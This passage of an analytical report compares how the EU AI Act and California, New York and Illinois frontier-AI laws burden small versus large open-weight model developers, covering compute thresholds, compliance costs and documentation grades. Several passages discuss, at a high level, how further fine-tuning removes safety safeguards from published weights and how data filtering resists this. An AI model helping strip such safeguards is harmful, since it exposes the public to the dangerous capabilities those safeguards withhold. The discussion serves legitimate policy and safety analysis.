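Anthropic mentioned the method in July 2026 as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, but has not used it in any of its products. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Hacking seems a likely example, since much of it is ordinary programming skill. The team also did not test how well the separation would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

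### Developers who start from someone else's weights

Filtering and modular training both require control of pretraining. A lab that fine-tunes Meta's or Alibaba's published weights can't remove text those models were already trained on, so if it had to filter, it would need to train a new model from scratch. For the lab in the earlier example, which spends $50,000 on fine-tuning, training a replacement the size of gpt-oss-20b would cost about $450,000 in computing before any filtering. If it didn't train a new model, it would have to rely on safeguards added after training, which have done worst in later tests.

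A lab could also start from a model that someone else has filtered, if a good enough one existed. Encouragingly, EleutherAI's filtered models still lacked the removed biology knowledge after the team trained them further on unrelated text, while a safeguard added after training quickly stopped working. The maker of a derivative model could therefore inherit the filter's protection at no cost, but might accidentally break an added safeguard.

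The critics' argument is stronger for these labs than for EleutherAI. Small developers are less able to pay for pretraining, so they are more likely to depend on other developers' weights and filtering choices. If a law applied the duty to everyone who releases a model, Meta could comply by filtering the data for its next training run, but a university that fine-tunes Llama would have to wait for Meta to do so. The university wouldn't have to wait if the law applied only to whoever did the pretraining.

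### An expensive duty or an impossible one

An expensive duty can favor large developers, because Meta can pay a fixed cost that a university may not be able to. But if no known method satisfies the duty, no developer can meet it, whatever it spends, and the duty works as a ban on releasing weights for large and small developers alike. The ban might still hurt them unequally, since Google and OpenAI could go on selling closed models, which a nonprofit that exists to publish its work could not do.

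No developer today could meet a strict tamper-resistance standard, under which nobody who downloads a model could remove its safeguards. The 21 models that failed in TamperBench included ones from Meta and Alibaba, so a lack of money can't explain the failures. Taken literally, the standard could never be met, because anyone with enough computing power and data could train the missing knowledge into the model, or train a new model without safeguards.

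Any workable standard therefore has to specify how much an attacker can spend, and that figure could favor large developers. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. With $1 million, an attacker could train EleutherAI's model from scratch about 30 times, so no safeguard could make a model of that size meet a standard set at $1 million. A model that cost $100 million to train could conceivably meet it. Lawmakers could avoid this perverse result by exempting models too weak to be dangerous, which would probably include EleutherAI's.

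A duty to filter out known hazardous text and publish the method would be far easier to meet. EleutherAI has done roughly that for biology, and a developer that already does its own pretraining could do the same for a few thousand dollars plus staff time. As long as the labeled data stays public, the duty would give large developers little advantage over small ones that train from scratch. However, it would require only a reasonable effort and would not guarantee the result.

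A regulator wanting a guaranteed result could instead require a model to withstand a set amount of further training. EleutherAI's models would pass at 10,000 steps, in one subject and on the team's own test. But researchers don't yet measure resistance the same way. EleutherAI's team scored answers to test questions and found that filtering withstood 305 million tokens of further training. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a smaller model predicted medical text and found that filtering alone withstood only about 100,000 tokens.

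## The EU AI Act and the Swiss university model Apertus

The EU's AI Act includes both the duties that critics object to and the thresholds that defenders rely on. Developers must document their models, and those with the largest models must also do adversarial testing. The Act applies to a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops the model and first supplies it on the European market, even for free or from outside the EU.

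### Two tiers of duties

The relevant rules cover general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. As a rough guide, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text, speech, images or video. The rules may still exclude a narrow model above that threshold or include a versatile one below it.

At the chip prices assumed above for gpt-oss, reaching the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000. EleutherAI's filtered models took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold, while gpt-oss-20b took about 3 × 10^23, which is above it. The threshold leaves out many academic models, but a small developer with a decent grant could easily cross it.

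The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk", such as a risk of major accidents or serious harm to public health. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk. A provider can contest its model's classification, but the duties apply until the Commission agrees.

| Duty | 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP | 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, open-source | Above 10^25 FLOP, open or closed |
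|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
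| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | No | Yes |

The duty to protect model weights from theft shows that lawmakers had closed models in mind, since it has little point once the provider has published the weights.

The upper threshold can miss strong models trained with little compute. The law firm briefing *The EU AI Act* (Slaughter and May, 2026) gives the example of a model distilled from a larger one, because the larger model's training compute doesn't count. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark. Anyone can distill from published weights, but most developers with the best private models to distill from are large.

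### What the open-source exemption requires

The provider of an open-source model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP has only two of these duties, the copyright policy and the training-data summary. To qualify, the provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The license must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) explains that the license may still require users to credit the provider and to share copies on the same terms. Many custom licenses would probably fail this test, for example because they restrict commercial use.

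The provider also can't charge for the model or otherwise monetize it, though posting it on a site like Hugging Face doesn't count as monetizing. This condition could favor large companies. Meta can give a model away and earn its money from advertising, while a startup that needs to earn money from its weights may lose the exemption.

The European Commission justifies the exemption by arguing that open models help research and are already fairly transparent. But a developer can publish weights without revealing what it trained them on or whether it respected copyright, so the duties on training data and copyright remain. Similar reasoning probably explains why the exemption ends at 10^25 FLOP, since publishing a dangerous model's weights lets outsiders study it but doesn't make it safer.

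The Act does not cover models developed solely for scientific research, but relying on this exemption would be risky for a university that offers its model to the public for general use. Even a free release can count as supplying the market if it forms part of a commercial activity. The developers of Apertus chose to comply with the Act.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Most labs that fine-tune other developers' models don't need the exemption, because they never become providers. A lab that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes a lower threshold of 15%.

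The lab in the earlier examples, which spends $50,000 on fine-tuning, could buy about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. It would not become a provider, because a third of gpt-oss-20b's training compute is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, three times as much.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, a fallback limit applies. For originals below the systemic-risk tier, the limit drops to a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22, which the same lab would just exceed. This should rarely matter for open-weight models, because the lab can work out the compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, and many developers disclose both. For originals in the systemic-risk tier, the fallback is a third of 10^25, and that much compute would cost more than $4 million.

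Even a developer that becomes a provider by modifying a model needs to summarize only the data it added, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. So the Act requires almost nothing of the fine-tuning labs that would struggle most with a duty to filter pretraining data.

### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It can now demand documents, commission independent evaluations, and order a provider to fix, restrict or recall a model. Providers that don't comply with its requests for information or evaluation face fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. The AI Office says it will keep relying mainly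 on technical discussions with companies and use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act's duties. Meta's Llama 3.1 therefore has more time than Apertus, which came out a month after those duties began.

The EU also amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify its technology laws. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in May. Most of the changes concern other parts of the Act, especially the rules for "high-risk" AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring or medicine, which were delayed. The European Commission had also proposed extending some paperwork relief from small companies to mid-sized ones, which it expected to help another 8,250 firms. The amendments kept the two tiers. In September 2026, the law firm Slaughter and May still criticized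 the reliance on training compute and urged the Commission to use its other ways of identifying risky models.

### Apertus under the Act

Apertus is a family of language models from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing center, CSCS. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). Training the larger one took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the smaller one about 7.2 × 10^23, so both are in the lower tier. Renting enough chips to train the larger model would cost roughly $6 million to $9 million at the prices used above.

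The models carry the Apache 2.0 license, a standard open-source license, so the Swiss team appears to need only a copyright policy and a training-data summary. Beyond these and the weights, it released its training code, scripts for rebuilding the training data, tests, intermediate versions of the models and a technical report of more than 100 pages. The OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, also lists a model card and well-documented datasheets. The blog post *Apertus why fully open matters more* (2026) says the model card links to an EU training-data summary and a document on the EU's Code of Practice.

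Writing the summary was probably the easy part. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers to stay away. To respect their wishes, the team checked which sites had opted out by January 2025 and removed their pages, even from copies of the web collected years earlier. It also filtered out personal information and toxic text, and dropped data with restrictive licenses from the later stages of training. Finally, it used a training method that discourages the model from reproducing its training text word for word. In the team's tests, this worked even on passages repeated 128 times during training.

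The Act doesn't require all of this, and the team hasn't published how much money or time it took. The technical report credits about 100 people, most of them presumably engineers and researchers whose main work wasn't compliance. Two of the 12 advisers came from Vischer, a Swiss law firm. Apertus shows that leading universities with a national supercomputer can meet the lower tier's duties, but it is weaker evidence that a ten-person lab could.

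However, smaller developers can reuse some of the work, as they can with EleutherAI's biology filter. The Apertus team published its lists of web domains that had opted out, along with datasets marked for compliance.

A published summary can still be inadequate. The team released Apertus 1.5 on July 14, 2026, and the Swiss National AI Institute (2026) dated its summary three days later. In August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin gave the summary a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. According to the lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), the summary disclosed that the team had used web crawlers but gave no details about them. The sections on public data sources and data processing got full marks. By early December, the grades had risen to B+ for transparency and A+ for usefulness.

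The Act did not require adversarial testing of Apertus, so the model's release is not evidence about the burden of such testing. According to the technical report, the developers ran standard safety tests and spot checks for harmful answers. They also warned users to do further testing before deploying the model.

### Do larger releasers document more?

If documentation were mainly a fixed cost, large companies should do it best. The training-data summaries offer a direct comparison, because every provider has to fill in the same template, including open-source providers, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, set out a method for grading them. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* applies it to the summaries that the group has managed to find,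 80 of them by early December 2026. These are some of the grades for open-weight models:

| Releaser | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias (startup) | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus, first version | A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | Luciole Base | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling | C+ | C+ |
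| Google | Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

The best training-data summaries come from small or public projects, while some of the richest companies in the world get Cs and Ds. This is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if compliance were a fixed cost. A likely reason is that a developer who already publishes its training data can simply describe it, while Meta or Google has trade secrets to protect and copyright lawsuits to consider. The hard part for them is disclosure, and a bigger compliance department doesn't make that easier.

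The grades measure quality, though, not how hard each developer worked. The researchers also see only developers who published a summary or whose models they noticed lacked one. A small lab that gave up on releasing its model would appear in neither group.

The AI Accountability Lab could find no summaries from many large companies. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with a summary. By December the lab's list also included summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance, but still none from Alibaba or Moonshot AI. OpenAI's gpt-oss was among the 46 models that the lab thought were missing a summary.

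Some developers have also signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those in the systemic-risk tier. Providers can use adherence to the Code to show compliance, but those that don't follow it have to show that their own approach is adequate. Slaughter and May point out that the Code goes further than the Act in many areas and that signing it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

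Meta refused to sign the Code, while the much smaller French company Mistral signed it. That would be odd if only the largest developers could comply. In the grades above, Mistral's summary scores the same as Meta's on transparency and slightly higher on usefulness.

Mistral does worse on a broader measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing, models and users. In the latest edition, Meta scored 31, down from 60 a year earlier, and Mistral scored 18, down from 55, according to Stanford University (2025). The researchers changed the criteria, which may explain part of each fall. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that Meta wrote its own report on Llama 4, while the researchers had to compile one for Mistral Medium 3. The two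 scores are therefore hard to compare, because companies that wrote their own reports generally scored much higher.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) doesn't show that larger open-weight developers document more. Of the five companies whose main models were open, it found two fairly transparent. IBM scored 95, and AI21 Labs, a far smaller company, scored 66. The other three, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, averaged 30. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency. Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mainly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

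The Index covers 13 companies and no universities or nonprofits, so it can't show whether a very small developer has the resources to document as much as IBM. A high score also doesn't guarantee compliance with the Act. IBM's score was the highest the Index has recorded, but the Trinity group could not find a training-data summary for its recent Granite models.

### What compliance would cost

The best-known estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models is from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a nonprofit that was arguing for binding rules, put these costs at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, and called this negligible. The estimate is for Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, a stricter set of rules than the EU adopted.

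For a model at 10^24 FLOP, the calculation starts with three costs:

- Five extra staff spend three months evaluating the model, at San Francisco salaries. This costs €362,500.
- An outside evaluation costs about €92,000, and one model in ten needs a second one, so the expected cost is about €101,000.
- Technical documentation and a quality management system, meaning formal procedures for checking compliance, cost €360,000.

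Compliance costs total about €824,000. The Future Society compares this with an investment of €60.7 million, made up of €19.3 million for chips, other equipment and energy and €41.4 million for a year's salaries. Compliance is 1.34% of the combined €61.5 million.

| Training compute | Investment | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
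| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The high end of the range therefore applies to the smallest models. Between the first row and the last, investment grows 33-fold but the cost of compliance only 1.7-fold, so compliance takes up 19 times as large a share of investment for the smaller model. The Future Society presented its estimate as evidence that the rules were affordable. The estimate supports that for the companies studied, but it also illustrates the critics' point about fixed costs.

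The weakest assumption is about salaries. The Future Society uses €41.4 million, half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022, for models of every size, and this figure makes up two-thirds of the investment at 10^24 FLOP. The Future Society also assumes that the developer buys all its chips, and it counts their full price against a single model.

A small lab would do neither. It could rent 10^24 FLOP of computing for about $1.4 million at the prices used above. If it employed ten people at €100,000 each, its total investment would be around €2.4 million, treating dollars and euros as equal. The same €824,000 would be about a third of that investment instead of 1.34%.

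Some of The Future Society's other assumptions make compliance look too expensive. Its estimate uses San Francisco salaries, which it notes are usually two to three times European ones. Halving them would still leave the small lab with a burden of about a quarter. Other choices make compliance look too cheap. The estimate assumes that every developer already has an adversarial testing team, which was true of OpenAI but wouldn't be true of many universities, and it leaves out the cost of delay.

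Most of this doesn't apply to the small lab under the law the EU adopted. A model at 10^24 FLOP doesn't need evaluations, and the Act doesn't require a quality management system for general-purpose models. If the lab's model is open-source, it needs only the copyright policy and the summary. If these cost €30,000, the upper figure that The Future Society cites for technical documentation, the burden would be a little over 1%, close to the original estimate but for a different reason. It could be much higher for a lab that had to clean up its training data first, as the Apertus team did.

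The AI Act's evaluation duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Future Society's figures for internal and outside evaluation at that level add up to about €620,000. For a developer that rents its chips, this would be 4% to 6% of a training run costing $10 million to $14 million. The expense would be negligible for Meta but might be significant for a mid-sized company whose model is just over the threshold.

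### Where 17% and €400,000 come from

Much higher figures have circulated since 2021. Mueller warned in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a small company could pay up to €400,000 for a single product, or about 40% of its profits. The Center for Data Innovation, where Mueller worked, also said that the Act would add 17% to all spending on AI. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) still uses both numbers to argue that compliance is expensive.

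Both figures go back to a study of high-risk AI systems that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and its partners did for the European Commission. Neither figure is about releasing a model, and the 2021 proposal didn't yet contain any rules for general-purpose models.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objects to how Mueller's think tank used the study. The 17% was an upper limit for a company that did not already meet any of the requirements, and CEPS expected only about 10% of AI systems to be high-risk. The €400,000 seems to be the sum of two other figures, up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. An EU official told Tech Monitor that the maximum came from an expert on medical devices and assumed a company was starting from nothing.

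ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports Mueller's reasonable reply that some companies would have to set up a quality management system, so leaving it out would understate their costs. The Commission's staff answered that most companies making AI systems already had one. Mueller's point is stronger for startups than for established manufacturers, but it doesn't apply to a university that publishes a model. If a company built a hiring tool on Apertus, the high-risk rules would apply to the tool.

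The low estimate also uses the Commission's 2021 figures for high-risk systems. The Future Society took its €360,000 for documentation and quality management from them, which is 44% of its total for a model at 10^24 FLOP. Most of that €360,000 is for a quality management system that the final Act doesn't require of such a model.

### What open developers asked for in 2023

The quality management system was also the main complaint of open-source groups. In *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, GitHub and three other organizations argued that volunteers could not meet several requirements of Article 28b. They said a quality management system would need dedicated staff who understood both the law and the technology, and that independent audits would be costly and, for many models, unnecessary. They added that developers using borrowed computers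 could not measure their energy use accurately. The draft also required providers to keep records for ten years, but EleutherAI had spent nearly three years as an informal volunteer group with no legal existence.

These arguments are better than a general complaint about cost. A group with no employees can't hire a compliance officer, whatever share of its budget it sets aside, and a cost expressed as a percentage of total investment doesn't reflect that. The groups proposed basic duties for every model, including technical documentation and risk assessment, and further duties only for models that were commercially deployed or exceeded some threshold.

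The EU largely adopted that structure, and below 10^25 FLOP it relaxed the requirements further than the groups had asked. Open-source providers in this lower tier don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, although the groups had been willing to prepare it. They also don't have to document energy use, and under the Code of Practice even providers without the exemption can give an estimate or explain what information is missing.

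The groups had less success with some other requests. They wanted the EU to clarify that posting a model in a public repository would not in itself trigger any duties, but under the final Act, a free release can count as supplying the market. Open-source providers must also still provide the training-data summary.

The EU AI Act gives no special treatment to open or noncommercial developers above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The larger Apertus model is at 63% of that threshold. If the Swiss team trained a model of the same size on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, it would exceed the threshold. Two universities and a supercomputing center would then have the same duty as Meta to do adversarial testing, unless they could persuade the Commission that their model didn't belong in that tier.

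## California, New York and Illinois: from SB 1047 to the laws that followed

In 2024, California came close to requiring developers of very large models to test them for misuse before release. The legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since passed lighter laws that share most of their definitions, though only California's is in force so far. Critics said SB 1047 would hurt small open developers, and supporters replied that the bill didn't cover those developers. The bill's text shows that the supporters were right about direct costs, but the critics had a better argument about what small developers would lose if companies like Meta stopped publishing weights.

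### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol.

Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It would have been barred from releasing the model if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. From 2026, it would have needed an outside audit every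 year.

The protocol had to explain how the tests dealt with changes made after training, including the removal of safeguards. For an open-weight model, that comes close to requiring the kind of adversarial evaluation OpenAI later ran on gpt-oss.

The $100 million test matters because computing gets cheaper. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed above, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If the price halved, a startup could reach 10^26 FLOP for $70 million, and a rule based on compute alone would cover it. SB 1047 would not have covered it, because the minimum training budget in scope would have stayed at $100 million. A $1 million evaluation would therefore have cost at most 1% of any covered training budget. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but the dollar threshold would have risen only with inflation.

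The maximum fine would also have risen with the cost of the training compute. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, it would have been 10% of that cost, or 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model in scope, the maximum first fine would have been $10 million.

Under SB 1047, a lab that fine-tuned a covered model would have become a developer in its own right only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. The $50,000 that the lab has in the earlier examples is half a percent of the dollar limit. Anyone below that limit "has no obligations under the bill", according to an unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*.

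According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the original developer would have stayed responsible for copies that other people modified cheaply. On this reading, Meta would have had to consider what a university or a criminal might do with its weights. But the bill's drafting is muddled. Read literally, its definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

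### What critics predicted

Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) argued that AI was already consolidating in the hands of a few large companies and that the bill would make this worse. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had also joined Hugging Face and EleutherAI in writing to Wiener, the Assembly and the governor's office. The statement said the letter offered ways to limit the harm to open-source developers.

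Other companies and their investors thought it unreasonable to hold open-source developers liable when those developers weren't seeking a profit and couldn't control what others did with their technology, as Miller (2024) reported in *Controversial California AI safety bill raises concerns about future of open-source products*. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, criticized the requirements as unclear.

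Students and faculty at the University of California, joined by researchers from more than 20 other institutions, expected the bill to discourage other developers from releasing open models, "to the detriment of our research", the magazine Reason reported. Brooks, writing as head of public policy at the startup Stability AI, similarly warned in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that a law that restricts open development indirectly can attract less scrutiny than one that does so directly.

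Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered the bill's critics. It called the requirements "not onerous" because they affected only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and denied that the bill would create "exorbitant costs for startups". It also pointed out that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's own control, so nobody would have to build a kill switch into published weights.

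### Which objections the text supports

The committee was right about direct costs. EleutherAI's filtered models cost about $31,000 each to train, gpt-oss-120b cost $4.2 million, and the larger Apertus model cost $6 million to $9 million, all far below $100 million. A university that released its own model or fine-tuned someone else's would have had no duties.

The liability objection is stronger, but it applies only to developers that spend over $100 million on a model. The bill did not exempt nonprofits, so one with a model that expensive would have had the same duties as Google. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its protocol with those of other developers of similarly powerful models. That would have been difficult for a startup with a single large model, since Google and OpenAI would probably have set the standard. The bill did limit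 liability in other ways, such as by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

The academics' argument is the strongest, because the bill could have hurt small labs it didn't cover. Meta would have had to take reasonable care that modified copies of its model didn't enable a catastrophe. No known safeguard reliably survives further training, so Meta could have published the weights with confidence only if its tests showed that the model lacked dangerous abilities in the first place. If Meta had kept the model closed, it could still have sold access, but a university that needed the weights for research would not have had them.

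The university's loss would have depended on which models Meta withheld. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, a month before the bill passed, and training it took 38% of the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Meta could have kept publishing models of that size without any duties under SB 1047. The loss would have come later, with models above the threshold, and many academic projects need much smaller ones. Ai2's Tulu 3 8B, for example, builds on the smallest Llama 3.1 model. The bill therefore posed a real risk to researchers who needed the strongest open models and a slight one to most others. The bill never took effect, so nobody knows how Meta would have responded.

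The legislature had already softened the bill over the summer. The June version required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk, while the final version required "reasonable care", a familiar negligence standard. The final version also added a $10 million spending threshold for fine-tuning. Under the June version, a lab that fine-tuned a model could have counted as a developer based on compute alone. Mozilla welcomed many of the changes but remained concerned about key provisions.

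### Newsom's reason for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He did not argue that the bill burdened small developers.

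Newsom's reasoning is nearly the opposite of the critics' complaint. A law based on it would cover models according to what they can do or how people use them. A university that trained a small model on virus genomes might then be covered, while Google's general chatbot might not be. Small developers might therefore have fared better under the bill Newsom vetoed than under such a law.

After the veto, Newsom convened the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The group advised against basing thresholds on compute alone and considered generic measures of company size even worse. California's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out the group's recommendations, but its thresholds are based on compute and company revenue.

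### The two levels of SB 53

In early July 2025, SB 53 had only a compute threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September, legislators had raised the figure to $500 million, dropped a planned audit requirement and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the same committee's September analysis. Z.AI, for example, had 2025 revenue of $105 million, which is just above the first revenue threshold and about a fifth of the second.

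Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The enacted text, reproduced in the AGORA database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides developers into two levels.

Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer". By the time it releases the model, it must publish a short report with seven items:

- the developer's website
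- a way to contact the developer
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

A model card that includes these items is enough, and somebody could write one in an afternoon.

A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has many more obligations. It must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and review it every year. Its report on each new model must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It must send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

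Developers at both levels must report serious safety incidents within 15 days and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But only large developers face the law's fines, so a startup that crossed the compute threshold and never published its short report would break the law without risking a fine under it.

SB 53 also fits open-weight models better than the EU's rules do, because on cybersecurity it requires developers to describe only how they secure unreleased weights. To count as a frontier developer, a lab must itself have used more than 10^26 FLOP, so just fine-tuning a model that Meta trained apparently would not qualify it.

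SB 53 could help small developers directly by reviving SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access. A university that trained its model there would spend less on chips, but the plan depends on the legislature providing the money.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, then signed a negotiated rewrite in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewrite made the act similar to SB 53. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

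| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | None | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Extra duties for large developers | No separate level | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
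| Testing before release | Required | Large developers describe their approach and results | Same as California | Same as California |
| Tamper-resistance | Reasonable care to add safeguards, including for derivatives | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required | Not required | Every year, for large developers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
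| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three enacted laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. New York and Illinois also make large developers file ownership details and contribute to the cost of enforcement. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, but only for their academic research on AI.

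A fixed maximum fine matters less to the biggest companies. A million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just passed the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for Google. SB 1047's fines would have risen with the cost of the model.

### Disclosure without required tests

None of the three laws requires tamper-resistance or the kind of adversarial testing OpenAI did on gpt-oss. A large developer has to describe how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. The laws don't specify which tests to run, what budget to assume for an attacker, or what result should stop a release. The committee's September analysis calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

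However, a large developer must comply with its own framework. If Meta promised to retrain and attack a copy of every frontier model before publishing the weights, it could face a fine for not doing so. This gives the laws some force, but a cautious company may respond by promising less.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor each year, publish a redacted copy of the audit report, and send it to the state. The auditor must know about frontier-model safety and can't have a financial interest in the developer. But the audit covers whether the developer met the law's framework requirements and doesn't test the model, so a developer that carefully follows an undemanding framework could still pass.

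WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reported that the tech trade group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. California legislators had shared some of this concern. When SB 53 still included audits, they delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. If good auditors are scarce in 2028, prices may be high, but no small developer will have to pay them. An audit that cost $1 million a year would be at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue.

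### Who the laws cover

The formula used earlier gives a rough idea of how close open-weight models come to 10^26 FLOP:

| Releaser | Model | Training FLOP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11% |
| Swiss universities | Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 235B | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5% |
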